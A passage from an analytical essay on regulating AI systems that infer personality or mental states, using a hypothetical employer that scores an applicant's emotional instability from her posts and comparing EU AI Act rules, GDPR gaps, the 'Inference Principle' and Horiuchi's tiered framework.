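The improvement saves 171 people from a false label and exposes 55 more people correctly.

Employers could already buy products with serious flaws of this kind a few years ago. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) audited Humantic AI and Crystal, two systems that estimated job applicants' personalities from text. Both produced substantially different profiles from the same person's CV and LinkedIn page. Crystal also often scored a CV differently when it was submitted as plain text rather than as a PDF. File format has no bearing on personality, so the auditors could show that the scores were not valid without measuring anyone's personality. According to a textbook they cite, repeated measurements should have a correlation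 of at least .90 before anyone uses a test to make decisions about individuals.

The EU's ban covers recruitment, but the Commission reads it as excluding written text, so it would not apply to this score. The ban might have applied if the employer had analysed the applicant's voice. This is uncertain because emotional instability is a lasting disposition, whereas the Act's examples of emotions are states such as anger and sadness. The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the ban covers even moods.

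The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems cover recruitment, so they would probably apply to the score from December 2027. The table compares the results.

| Rule | Low accuracy | High accuracy | Does the result change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban, on the Commission's reading | Does not apply to text | Does not apply to text | No |
| EU high-risk rules | May fail the requirements on testing and accuracy | Legal if it meets the other requirements | Probably |
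| Right to reasonable inferences | Fails on reliability | Passes on reliability, but the employer must justify using her posts for this purpose | Possibly |
| Horiuchi, if she knows about the score and has a real alternative | Tier 3, but the employer lacks the evidence to use it | Tier 3, and the employer may use it with safeguards | Yes |
| Horiuchi, if the score is secret or unavoidable | Presumptively prohibited | Presumptively prohibited | No |
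| Validity Case | The employer must withhold or suspend use | The employer may make limited use if it also shows relevance to the job and other laws allow it | Yes |

Horiuchi places this case in Tier 3. That seems right only if the applicant knows about the score and can decline it without losing her chance at the job, or if instability is not a core attribute. But instability is close to mental health, and it could reveal a vulnerability. If the employer searched her posts without telling her, or turned away everyone who objected, Horiuchi's rule would presumptively prohibit the score.

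Higher accuracy could even make the rule stricter. Once employers trust the score, they may treat a request for an ordinary interview as a sign of instability, as with the withheld stress scores. The interview would then no longer be an equivalent alternative, so the answer to question 5 would become yes and the practice would move from Tier 3 to presumptive prohibition.

The employer could reply that the applicant published her posts. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* discusses an "Inference Principle", under which a person who waives her privacy over some information also waives it over anything others infer from it. If this principle is true, even an accurate score would not violate the applicant's privacy, though rejecting her because of the score might still be unfair.

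The principle is plausible when the inference is obvious. Someone who posts her wedding photographs can't complain if people conclude that she is married. The principle is much less plausible when software finds signs of instability in the punctuation of film reviews she wrote ten years ago, because she could not have known what she was revealing. Wachter and Mittelstadt similarly worry that people are losing the ability to predict how their actions will affect the way others see them.

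### Objections

A law about "mental-state inference" might encourage people to treat an unreliable score as a fact about someone's mind. Horiuchi acknowledges this danger but replies that the rules would regulate what people attribute to one another without certifying any of it as true. An applicant could challenge the label "unstable" without conceding that it describes anything real. This is a good answer in court, but it helps less in the market, where a vendor could advertise that its product meets the Tier 3 standards and managers could mistake that for proof that it works. The Validity Case offers some protection, since an assessor can find that a claim has no defensible meaning.

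The rules might also cover too much. Horiuchi's trigger excludes spelling assistants, recommendations based only on what people have chosen, and general-purpose models that could infer moods but haven't been set up to do so. But it would probably cover a chatbot trained to recognise distress, even if the chatbot kept no record and only softened its tone. Because a user in crisis is vulnerable, the chatbot would fall under at least Tier 2 and would normally need the user's explicit consent. Asking a suicidal person to consent to detection would be a poor way to help. Horiuchi allows exceptions to consent where there is a specific legal basis and no less intrusive method would work. The New York and California laws on companion chatbots might provide that basis. Where no such law exists, the rule could discourage companies from trying to detect users in danger.

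Data-protection lawyers can object that much of this duplicates existing law. Hungary's regulator used existing law to stop Budapest Bank from analysing emotions in voice recordings. Horiuchi accepts that the model should add nothing where a law already provides notice, an effective challenge, independent audit and a prohibition. But the GDPR has gaps. Its article on automated decisions applies only when a decision is solely automated. Under official guidance, an employer can't avoid the article by having somebody rubber-stamp the score, but can avoid it by having a recruiter with real authority consider the score along with other evidence. Even then, Horiuchi's Tier 3 would require evidence that the score was valid. Wachter and Mittelstadt add that companies define the purpose of their own data processing, often vaguely, which weakens the GDPR's requirement that data be relevant to that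 purpose.

Horiuchi thinks the most serious alternative is to regulate only harmful activities, such as secret manipulation or unjustified rejection, with no special category for inferences. Horiuchi would prefer that approach where a law can define the harmful act and identify who is responsible. But a score may be passed on several times before anyone acts on it. Suppose a clinic calibrates a mood detector on patients who want help, and an employer later obtains the scores to screen applicants. A rule about hiring would apply only at that last step, and the employer may not know how the clinic produced the scores or whether the patients were cooperating. Horiuchi would require the clinic to record those conditions from the start and would restrict the transfer of scores, so that a patient could object before an employer saw hers.
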